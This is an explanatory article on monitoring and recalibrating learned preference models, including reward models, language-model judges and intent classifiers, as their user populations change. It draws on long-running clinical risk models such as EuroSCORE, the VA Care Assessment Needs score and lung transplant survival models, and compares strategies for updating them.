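# Monitoring and recalibrating learned preference models as their user populations change

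## Calibration, preference models and how a population changes

A learned preference model uses past examples of people's judgements to predict what they want, approve of or intend. Companies that build AI systems use several kinds. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. A language-model judge stands in for a human rater, for instance when a developer compares two versions of a product. An intent classifier sorts incoming messages by purpose, and its output may determine whether a user sees a crisis line number. The judgements behind each model came from particular people at a particular time. When the model is used with other people, or with the same people after their habits change, its probabilities can become inaccurate even though nobody has changed the model.

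Medicine has faced this problem for longer. Hospitals use clinical prediction models, often plain regression formulas, to estimate a patient's chance of having a disease or of dying after an operation, and researchers have studied for over a decade how those estimates become less accurate over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no such model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. The remedy is to monitor the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and to recalibrate it when the two diverge. Recalibration ranges from adding a single constant to fitting a curve.

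### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, the event occurs in about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases, usually measured by the AUC, or c-statistic. Across all pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not, the AUC is the share in which the patient who had the event has the higher prediction. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

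A model can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Take ten patients whose true risks happen to be known, and a model that doubles every one of them:

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Prediction | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Event | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

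All 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 1. The true risks would also give an AUC of 1, since doubling them doesn't change the patients' order. But the predictions add up to four events, and only two occurred. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 50% would treat four patients based on these predictions and none based on the true risks.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) uses two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk as a warning example. In a validation on 2 million patients, QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had one of 0.776, so NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

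Statisticians summarise such errors with two numbers from a small regression of outcomes on predictions:

logit P(event) = α + β · logit(prediction), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The calibration intercept α should be 0; a negative value means predictions are too high on average. The calibration slope β should be 1; a value below 1 means predictions are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones). Some analysts fit both at once, as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* does, while others hold β at 1 when they estimate α, so that α measures only the average error. Doubling the predictions worsens both α and β because it adds 0.71 to patient A's log-odds and 2.40 to patient J's, making the predictions higher and more extreme.

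It is hard to guess from event rates whether a model's predictions will be too high or too low in a new population. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Its predictions were too high in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63, even though the disease was more common there, at 44% of 4,888 patients.

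Two other measures are common in machine learning. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between predictions p and outcomes y (1 or 0):

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the ten patients it is 0.094 with the true risks and 0.115 with the doubled ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap in each, weighted by the number of cases n_b in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed frequency − mean prediction|

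Calibration and ranking ability should be assessed together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) compares two spam filters on mail that is 60% spam. The first gives every message a 60% probability of being spam, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it cannot sort the mail. The second gives half the messages 95% and the other half 5%, when 80% and 40% of them are spam. Its ECE is 0.25, and its Brier score is 0.27, worse than the first filter's 0.24. But the second filter does separate likelier spam from the rest, so replacing its two outputs with 80% and 40% lowers its Brier score to 0.20. Rescaling cannot help the first filter, because it gives every message the same score. This is why models that still rank well are worth recalibrating.

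Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues define four levels of calibration that one could require of a model. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the event rate, and weak calibration requires that the calibration intercept and slope be right. Moderate calibration requires that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event, and likewise for every other predicted risk. Strong calibration requires the same for every combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as utopian. Checking moderate calibration requires a calibration curve, and they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a usable one.

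### Preference models

For a reward model, the outcome is a person's choice. The data consist of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer somebody picked. People find this easier than grading; as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can often say confidently which of two is better. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into a probability:

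P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair that it ranks incorrectly by 2 points adds 2.13, so most of the adjustment comes from mistakes. Developers then use the scores to train the policy, the language model that produces the answers.

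The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions, and a raw reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Doubling every score keeps the same predicted winners but raises a 73% probability to 88%, much as with the ten patients.

The training loss favours calibration because its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Anthropic's researchers tested this in practice in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Models trained only on judgements of helpfulness were very well calibrated on held-out comparisons, while models also trained on judgements of harm were slightly underconfident. The researchers concluded that the scores could be trusted to encode the probability of human preference, at least on data like the training data and for users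 whom the crowdworkers represented well. The second condition matters because the crowdworkers were mostly based in the United States, the 20 or so most prolific had at one stage supplied about 80% of the data, and the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers' own choices only about 63% of the time.

Other checks have been less reassuring. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrects the probabilities of open reward models before using them, because those probabilities may be overconfident. *CHARM* (2025) compares the win rates that a reward model implies for whole chatbots with those from human votes, and finds that the model overvalues some chatbots. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE for reward models on a public benchmark. The better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the match was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and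 precise instructions. The benchmark designates one answer as best, so it is a rather different test from measuring calibration on a population whose preferences are split.

For a split population, calibration means that the predicted share of people who prefer an answer matches the actual share. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, require this for every pair of answers. They score a set of reward functions by the squared gap between the fraction of the functions that favour an answer and the fraction of annotators who do. This resembles the strong calibration that medical researchers have given up on. Preferences are easier to check than medical risks in one respect, because a developer can show the same two answers to a hundred people and count their choices, whereas a patient's outcome, such as whether they have a heart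 attack, can be observed only once.

In another respect, preference models are harder, because disagreement between raters is often legitimate and one number cannot show where it comes from. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a painting for which a model predicts contentment and sadness at 50% each. The prediction is calibrated whether half the viewers feel content and half feel sad, or every viewer is torn between the two. Finding out who is looking helps only in the first case.

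A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to grade or compare outputs. It often returns a verdict without a usable probability, and Roitman describes the confidence that such models state in words as notoriously unreliable. A probability can be estimated by asking the same question many times and counting the verdicts, but an estimate within 10 percentage points takes about 97 runs, and one within 5 points takes 385. Even then, the count measures the judge's consistency rather than people's opinions. An intent classifier is closer to a diagnostic test, because it infers a person's purpose from the message that purpose produced.

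### How a population changes

Covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs, x, change but the relation between those inputs and the outcome it predicts, P(y | x), stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the hypothetical example of a blood glucose monitor trained on data from obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. The same shift occurs when a chatbot's reward model, trained on programmers' questions, starts to score answers to schoolchildren's homework. The model may be badly wrong on the new inputs because it had few examples like them in training. The shift would not matter if the model had learned the relation correctly for all inputs.

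Some authors use the term more loosely. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) would drop the requirement that P(y | x) stay fixed, since an unmeasured factor can change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. That is realistic, but the strict definition is more useful for choosing a repair because it distinguishes a lack of data from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

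Under label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but the cases within each outcome class look the same as before. This assumption is natural when the outcome causes the input, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains with diseases and their symptoms. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions the example of a pandemic, when the same cough is more likely to indicate the disease. The assumption also suits intent classifiers well. Suppose 1% of messages come from people in crisis, and a certain wording is nine times as common among them as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a message with that wording has an 8% chance of coming from someone in crisis. If the product then becomes popular with students under strain and 10% of messages come from people in crisis, that chance rises to 50%. This shift changes every message's log-odds by the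 same amount, so adjusting the classifier's intercept can correct its predictions.

Concept drift is a change in which prediction is correct for the same input. After 2020, radiologists might label a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray as COVID-19 when they would earlier have labelled it bacterial pneumonia. The Anthropic researchers thought they might have seen something similar in their raters, whose comparisons showed smaller differences between chatbots than in an earlier experiment. The main difference between the experiments was a technical setting, but the researchers also thought that the crowdworkers might have changed, or might have come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual training methods assume fixed preferences, and so treat a real change in preference as noise in the labels.

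A reward model's input usually includes the prompt and the answers but not who is asking, so the correct prediction can change with the user population even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 80% of experts and 30% of beginners prefer the terse answer to some question. With nine experts to every beginner, the correct prediction is 75%. Once beginners make up 60% of users, it is 50%. This is concept drift for a model without information about the user, though it would be covariate shift if the input included whether the user was an expert or a beginner. A new prediction of 50% would be calibrated for the whole population but still 30 points too low for the experts.

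Real populations usually change in several ways at once. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that estimates American veterans' risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of veterans who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and 19 of the model's inputs shifted markedly, including outpatient visits and telehealth use.

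### Errors that change a decision

Not every miscalibration is worth repairing. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. If the true probability is p, acting costs (1 − p) · C_FP on average and holding back costs p · C_FN. The two are equal at the decision threshold

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and it pays to act above it. With costs of 1 and 9, t is 0.10. This happens to be the level at which Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues imagine a doctor suggesting a biopsy for high-grade prostate cancer, where a model that overestimates risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies.

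Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.12 when the true risk is 0.06. The doctor acts, with an expected loss of 0.94, when holding back would have had an expected loss of 0.54. If instead the model gives 0.80 when the true risk is 0.70, the doctor would have acted either way. The second error is larger, and ECE would count it as worse, but it harms nobody. Value-relevant miscalibration is a probability error like the first, which changes a decision and so harms the people the model is meant to serve. At a threshold of 0.10, only two of the ten predictions in the table are value-relevant errors, those for patients C and D. Patient J's prediction is off by 45 points but does not change the decision. The error on the crisis message from the previous example is worse than any of these, because a classifier that has not been updated still gives it 8%, just below the threshold, when the true figure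 is 50%.

Whether an error is value-relevant depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on the model. If a miss is treated as 19 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 9 times, the threshold falls to 0.05, and the prediction of 0.12 for a true risk of 0.06 becomes harmless because both numbers are above the threshold. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and for a crisis classifier it is far from obvious how many needless interruptions are as bad as leaving one person without help.

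The definition fits reward models less well. When a reward model picks the better of two answers, and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 changes which answer the user reads. When its score is the training signal, there is no threshold, and any error in the scores can push the policy somewhat in the wrong direction. The two mistakes are also unlikely to be equally bad. On a set of test comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's 2022 model chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with a human average of 75%. In each of its few confident mistakes, it scored a polished answer with misleading content above an honest admission of ignorance.

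## Heart surgery, kidney injury and veterans' hospital admissions: three risk models followed for years

The best evidence of how prediction models decay comes from health systems whose records let researchers apply one fixed formula to many years of patients and compare its predictions with what happened. One long series covers a European score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, another covers a group of models for kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, and the largest covers a score that identifies veterans at high risk of hospital admission or death. In all three cases, the models came to predict more events than occurred, though they still ranked patients about as well as before. The excess built up over a decade in the heart surgery score and appeared within about a year in the score for admission or death.

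### EuroSCORE: riskier patients and fewer deaths

EuroSCORE estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. It dates from 1999, and its logistic version adds up weighted risk factors:

logit P(death) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the patient or the operation, such as age, a recent heart attack or emergency surgery, and each β is a weight estimated from the original patients. The intercept β₀ stands for everything the inputs leave out, including the quality of surgery and aftercare at the time. Surgeons use the score when deciding with a patient whether to operate, and auditors use it to judge whether a hospital's death rate is reasonable for the patients it treats.

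Van Calster and colleagues, in their article on validation, report how the score performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell from about 0.73 to 0.37.

Predictions could rise while deaths fell because the x's changed and β₀ did not. The average age of patients rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Bypass surgery on its own, a relatively safe operation, fell from 67.5% of procedures to 51.2%. With fixed weights, changes like these push the predictions up. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and postoperative care improved, so a patient with given characteristics became less likely to die, but the formula had no input that reflected this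 improvement. Crude mortality fell by about a third, while mortality relative to predicted risk fell by half. Better care may also have contributed to the change in patients by making surgeons willing to operate on people they would once have turned away.

The predictions may instead have risen because hospitals began to record risk factors more thoroughly, which would raise the average score even if the patients had not changed. Van Calster and colleagues point out that putting a model into use can improve the measurement of its inputs.

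Figures for older patients help to separate the two explanations. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a complete national series from 2002 to 2016:

| Age | Mean predicted risk, first and last year | Observed mortality, first and last year | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 7.9% → 10.6% | 5.1% → 3.0% | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| 80 and over | 14.2% → 15.0% | 8.9% → 4.4% | 0.63 → 0.29 |

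The average score rose by a third among people in their seventies and hardly at all among those over eighty, but the ratio in the last column fell by almost the same amount in both groups. If more complete records alone had raised the younger group's scores, that group's ratio should have fallen further, assuming that care improved equally for both. So the patients in their seventies probably had become riskier, which means their higher scores were correct and the error came from the improvement in survival.

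A new intercept alone would not have repaired the model, because that improvement did not cut every patient's odds of dying by the same factor. For the last year of the British and Irish series, a new intercept would have subtracted roughly 1.05 from each patient's log-odds, turning a predicted risk of 10% into 3.7%. But some of the weights were also out of date. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) let the weights vary over time and found that some hardly moved, including the one for the urgency of the operation. Others, such as those for the heart's pumping function and for surgery on the aorta in the chest, came to imply less risk than the fixed model assumed. A new intercept would therefore have left the predictions too high for patients having aortic surgery and somewhat too low for others.

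These errors can mislead both patients and auditors. A patient told the risk is 8% when it is actually 3% may refuse an operation that would have helped. With a national ratio of 0.37, a hospital where patients died at twice the national rate would have a ratio of 0.74 and would still appear to be doing better than expected.

The developers collected new data in 2010 and produced EuroSCORE II from 22,381 patients in 43 countries. It soon overestimated mortality as well, at least in the Netherlands. van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, checked it quarter by quarter on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Predicted mortality ranged from 3.4% to 4.2% and observed mortality from 1.9% to 3.6%. The overestimation affected every major type of operation, while the c-statistic stayed between 0.82 and 0.89. The overestimation did not grow much over the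 seven years, which suggests that the model never fitted Dutch hospitals rather than that it became less accurate there. These results call for some caution because more than a third of the patients had at least one missing value, which the researchers filled in statistically. According to EuroSCORE's own website, the second version now needs recalibration too. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality* (2026) re-estimated it for deaths within 120 days of bypass surgery, using 45,016 Dutch operations, and the new version was better calibrated than the old one on 16,374 Swedish operations.

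### Kidney injury: seven models from the same admissions

EuroSCORE is a single regression formula, so its history doesn't show whether a more flexible kind of model would have lasted longer. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) compared several kinds in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. The models estimated each patient's risk of developing acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. The researchers built seven models from the 2003 admissions to veterans' hospitals across the United States, then applied them unchanged to the admissions of the next nine years. Some were regressions, and others used machine learning, including a neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. All seven learned from the same admissions, so any difference in how their performance changed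 over time came from the method.

All the models kept their ability to rank patients, with c-statistics staying around 0.75. But the incidence of kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that still predicted 7.7% on average in 2012 would have overpredicted by about a quarter. Overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network, whose predictions also remained accurate over ranges of risk that covered more of the admissions.

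Davis and colleagues connected these patterns with two changes in the data. Overprediction grew as the rate of kidney injury fell, and the methods' results diverged when the associations between the inputs and kidney injury changed. The study did not isolate the mechanism, but part of it can be inferred. The average prediction of a model that is not updated can fall only if its inputs change. If the predictions of the random forest and the neural network stayed close to the falling incidence, the inputs must have reflected some of that fall in a form that the regressions could not use.

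Changes in the patients could explain this. Over those years they became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and they took more medication. A standard regression gives each of these factors a fixed weight and adds them up, so if the weights are positive it predicts more kidney injury. A random forest can learn that a drug is dangerous mainly for patients whose kidneys are already weak, so it need not raise the prediction for everyone else who takes it. But if incidence fell because of better care that no input recorded, the random forest would overpredict too.

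Flexibility, too, may be only part of the explanation. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2017 dissertation on the same hospitals, also compared models of death within 30 days of admission, and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. Such a penalty shrinks a regression's weights without making it more flexible, which suggests that the ordinary regression drifted partly because its weights fitted the training year too closely.

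The 2025 review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions with contrasting results. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while random forests and a related tree method gave slightly too extreme predictions, with slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. This error differs from overprediction, so both findings could be right. A hospital would still be unwise to choose an algorithm in the hope of avoiding maintenance, because Davis and colleagues found that calibration worsened with every method they tried. They recommended that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift and not rely only on yearly or twice-yearly updates.

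### The veterans' Care Assessment Needs score

The Care Assessment Needs score, the model of veterans' 90-day risk mentioned earlier, covers more than 5 million people. Like EuroSCORE, it comes from a logistic regression, but the Veterans Health Administration (VA) converts the probabilities into percentile ranks from 0 to 99. Several VA operations treat a score of 90 or more as high risk. Kolla and colleagues studied a version the VA estimated from 2016 records and began using in January 2019. They applied its original weights to 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans, taking each veteran's last score of the year and counting events up to the following March.

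The yearly figures, some of them worked out here from the published rates, are as follows:

| Scores from December | Mean predicted risk | Observed event rate | Share of flagged veterans who had an event | Share of veterans with an event whom the score had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
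| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

The fourth column is the positive predictive value and the last is the sensitivity. For the first three years hardly anything changed, and the average prediction was almost exactly right. Then the event rate fell by about a fifth while the predictions stayed the same. Positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over the whole period, and Kolla and colleagues estimate that the score produced 18,288 more false positives in the final year than it would have at the 2016 rate.

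The researchers date the pronounced changes to the COVID-19 pandemic, when people avoided hospitals and many appointments moved to the telephone, but the timing fits only partly. The largest one-year drop in positive predictive value, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The researchers counted events for the later set up to March 2020, when the pandemic had just reached American hospitals. Their two shorter comparisons, of 2016 with 2018 and of 2019 with 2020, both leave out the change from 2018 to 2019. Something besides the pandemic probably contributed. For instance, care prompted by the score could have prevented some admissions after January 2019, though the published figures cannot confirm this.

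Most of the fall in positive predictive value is a matter of arithmetic. The VA always flags the top tenth of veterans, so

positive predictive value = sensitivity × event rate / 0.10

With a sensitivity of 48%, an event rate of 3.8% gives a positive predictive value of 18.2%, and an event rate of 3.0% gives 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues observed. The score was as good at finding veterans who went on to have an event in 2020 as it had been in 2016. Its positive predictive value fell because fewer veterans had events while the VA kept flagging the same number of people.

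This also helps explain why some inputs shifted although the population's basic make-up barely changed. The average age stayed at 62, the share of women rose from 8.0% to 9.6%, and the average number of chronic conditions went from 2.1 to 2.2. Diagnoses and prescriptions were also stable. The 19 inputs that did shift mostly recorded contact with the health system, including days in hospital and blood tests. Some of them distinguish a normal test result from no result, so a veteran who skips a blood test can get a different score with no change in health.

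Kolla and colleagues suspected that these inputs caused the drift. They retrained the model on the 2016 records, first without any of these inputs and then without one type at a time, and the drift did not lessen on any measure. Their article's summary nevertheless calls demographic, utilisation and laboratory variables significant contributors. The retraining result is evidence against that, and the fall in the event rate is enough to explain most of what they saw.

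They recommend retraining on new data after large and lasting changes, such as the growth of telehealth. New weights could correct the probabilities, but they could restore the old positive predictive value only by improving the ranking. With an event rate of 3.0%, the flagged tenth would have to contain about 62% of the veterans who have an event, up from 48%. Such a large improvement seems unlikely, because the old weights had not become worse at ranking.

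Recalibration would do even less, because the VA flags people by rank. If it cut every veteran's odds by a fifth to correct for the lower event rate, all the probabilities would fall, but the top tenth would contain the same people. The same is true of any adjustment that keeps the predictions in the same order, including fitted curves. If the VA instead flagged everyone above a fixed probability, lowering the probabilities would reduce the number of people flagged. With a percentile rule, it can change the list only by re-ranking veterans or by flagging a larger or smaller share of them.

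The probabilities still matter where staff read them as risks, and Kolla and colleagues found them miscalibrated in the highest-risk groups, where decisions are most likely to depend on them. Changes in who is flagged also affect reporting. The share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit, which the VA tracks, was 2.9% for 2018 and 2.8% for 2020. Among the flagged veterans who received a visit, however, the proportion who neither died nor were admitted within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%, so a manager comparing the two years would be comparing rather different groups of patients.

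### Speed, causes and warning signs

These histories don't establish a standard rate of decay. EuroSCORE's ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell by an average of 6% or 7% a year for a decade, so a review every two or three years would have caught the problem early enough. Reviews that far apart would have been too infrequent for the Care Assessment Needs score. A review of the December 2018 scores would have found nothing wrong, but a year later the model was predicting about a quarter too many events.

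The models overpredicted because events became rarer in these hospitals over these years, for reasons the models could not take into account. A model would underpredict if events became more common for similar reasons. In heart surgery and kidney injury, the patient mix and the associations between individual inputs and outcomes changed at the same time, so label shift alone does not describe what happened. A new intercept would have removed much of the average error in either case without making the predictions right for every group.

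AUC would have given no useful warning in any of the three cases, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Overall accuracy can be even less informative. The Care Assessment Needs score classified 89.87% of veterans correctly in both 2016 and 2020, because a gain in true negatives offset an equal loss of true positives.

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs at once, without waiting to see who dies or is readmitted, but this can give false alarms. In the Dutch data on EuroSCORE II, planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total, a much larger shift than most of those among veterans, yet van Dijk and colleagues saw no substantial change in the model's performance. The warning can also come too late. Most of the input shifts that Kolla and colleagues found came between December 2019 and December 2020, after the largest drop in positive predictive value. Monitoring inputs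 would also have missed the main fault in EuroSCORE, which arose because survival improved among similar patients.

*Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration worsened before discrimination did. Missing inputs, data delays and changes in which inputs were available often preceded the loss of calibration, and were more strongly associated with it than demographics or the event rate were. The weak association with the event rate seems to conflict with the results for the veterans' score, where the event rate explains nearly all of the loss of calibration. One possible reason is that a model that reads live hospital records can fail when a laboratory feed breaks, which could not happen to a formula that researchers apply afterwards to a cleaned registry. A hospital would want to monitor its data feeds in any case, since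 a broken feed needs repair whether or not the population has changed.

The number of alerts is another signal that is easy to monitor. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite a sepsis model whose alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic, so the hospital had to switch it off. Such a surge can occur only when a model alerts above a fixed probability. The Care Assessment Needs score always flags a tenth of veterans, so its alert count would have looked normal throughout.

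Only comparing predictions with outcomes would have revealed all three problems, but this check needs many events. Van Dijk and colleagues chose three-month periods so that each would contain about 100 deaths, and reaching that number took data from all 16 Dutch heart centres. An average centre has six or seven deaths a quarter, so it would need almost eight years to collect the 200 deaths suggested for a calibration curve. By then, the oldest cases would be a poor guide to current patients. A single centre can check its average prediction much sooner, but it has to pool data with others for a more detailed check.

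### How common decay is

The most direct attempt to count how often clinical models deteriorate is *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (2021). Guo, Pfohl and colleagues screened 4,457 publications for studies that had tried to protect a clinical model against changes over time, and found 15. All 11 studies that measured calibration reported that it got worse, but only three of the 12 that measured discrimination reported a decline. Those three all used data from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital where a change of record-keeping system had altered the models' inputs. The other nine, which found no clear decline, each used data from several centres.

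The contrast between calibration and discrimination is probably real, since it agrees with the three cases and with the way AUC works. The figure of 11 out of 11 is a poor estimate of how often models decay, because Guo and colleagues included only studies that had tried a remedy, and researchers who find a model still working well have little reason to test one. The studies also overlap with the evidence above, since four of the 15 have Davis as first author and another is the heart surgery study by Hickey and colleagues. The 15 studies also differed in how large a change they counted as deterioration. The most frequently reported cause was a change in the outcome rate, which eight of them mentioned. Recalibration restored calibration in all seven studies that tried it, though it often did not improve discrimination.

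Cabanillas Silva and colleagues' study is a useful counterweight because they tested for drift without knowing whether they would find it. They trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. AUC did not change significantly for any of the six models. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but did not for kidney injury, the condition for which the American regressions had drifted. However, the follow-up was only three or four years, and the models were newer and more flexible than those regressions.

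They also asked whether the shifts made the models less useful for decisions, using a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients, and t is the decision threshold. The last factor weights each false positive by its harm relative to that of a missed case. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years for any of the models, so some reported calibration drift may be harmless. But delirium and sepsis each affected only about 1% to 2% of patients in these hospitals, and with so few cases a moderate loss of net benefit could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

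If nine false alarms are as bad as one miss, the same formula shows that the net benefit of flagging the top tenth of veterans by score fell from 0.91 per 100 veterans in 2016 to 0.47 in 2020. Sensitivity did not change, so net benefit fell because a tenth of all veterans were still flagged even though fewer were at serious risk.

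## Lung transplant survival: five ways of updating compared

A hospital that finds its model overpredicting has to decide how much of the model to change. Larger changes can correct more complicated errors but need far more data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) provides an unusually direct comparison because it applied five strategies to the same lung transplant patients over six years.

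### From a new intercept to a new model

Let p be the original model's prediction and p′ the updated one. The possible updates, from least to most change, are:

| Update | Formula | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | p′ = p | 0 |
| New intercept | logit p′ = a + logit p | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | logit p′ = a + b · logit p | 2 |
| Refitting | logit p′ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ, with every β estimated again | k + 1 |

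The analyst estimates a and b from recent patients with the same regression that measures the calibration intercept and slope, so measuring the error also gives the values needed to correct it. Recalibration needs only predictions and outcomes, whereas refitting needs every patient's inputs, which hospitals may be reluctant to share with each other.

Take a patient with a predicted 20% chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant. Among the patients used to build the model 17.8% died within a year, and over the next six years 13.2% did. If the patients' characteristics had not changed, the new intercept would be about

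a = logit(0.132) − logit(0.178) = −1.88 + 1.53 = −0.35

The patient's log-odds fall from −1.39 to −1.74, which lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. Everyone's odds fall by 30%, so a prediction of 50% becomes 41% and one of 5% becomes 3.6%.

If the patients' characteristics have changed too, event rates alone give the wrong intercept. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, updated a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to do harm. In the original patients 20% of cancers were indolent, compared with 49% in men whose cancer was found by screening. Those rates differ by 1.37 in log-odds, but the correct adjustment was 2.58, because the model gave the screened men lower predictions than its original patients. The analyst must therefore estimate the intercept *a* with a regression that includes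 each patient's prediction.

The closed testing procedure of Vergouwe and colleagues chooses among the four options. It compares the refitted model with each simpler one, using the statistic

D = 2 · (log-likelihood of refitted model − log-likelihood of simpler model)

A large D means that the observed outcomes are much less probable under the simpler model. The analyst works through three tests:

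1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the new-intercept version. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept-and-slope version. If the difference is not significant, adopt that version, and if it is, adopt the refitted model.

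For the prostate model, D was 326 in the first test, so the model clearly needed some update. In the second test D was only 7.3 (p = 0.40), so a new intercept was enough. An analyst who had run only the first test might have adopted the refitted model, whose calibration slope was 0.86 after correcting for the use of the same men to fit and test it.

### Twenty-four quarters of transplants

In the United States, the Lung Allocation Score helps determine who receives donor lungs, and it is based partly on predicted survival after a transplant. Regulators also use such predictions to evaluate transplant programmes. The score came into use in 2005 and had been updated only twice by 2015. Schnellinger and colleagues used the score's inputs to build a model on 2,853 patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, then followed 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. They divided this second period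 into 24 quarters, each with about 456 patients and 60 deaths. Each quarter, they updated the latest version of the model on that quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's.

Without updating, the Brier score was 0.118. Both kinds of recalibration lowered it to 0.113, closed testing lowered it to 0.116, and refitting left it at 0.118. Quarterly refitting also lowered the calibration slope to 0.021, when it should be 1. With the matching intercept of −1.835, the estimated true risk was 13.2% for patients given a prediction of 10% and 13.8% for patients given 50%.

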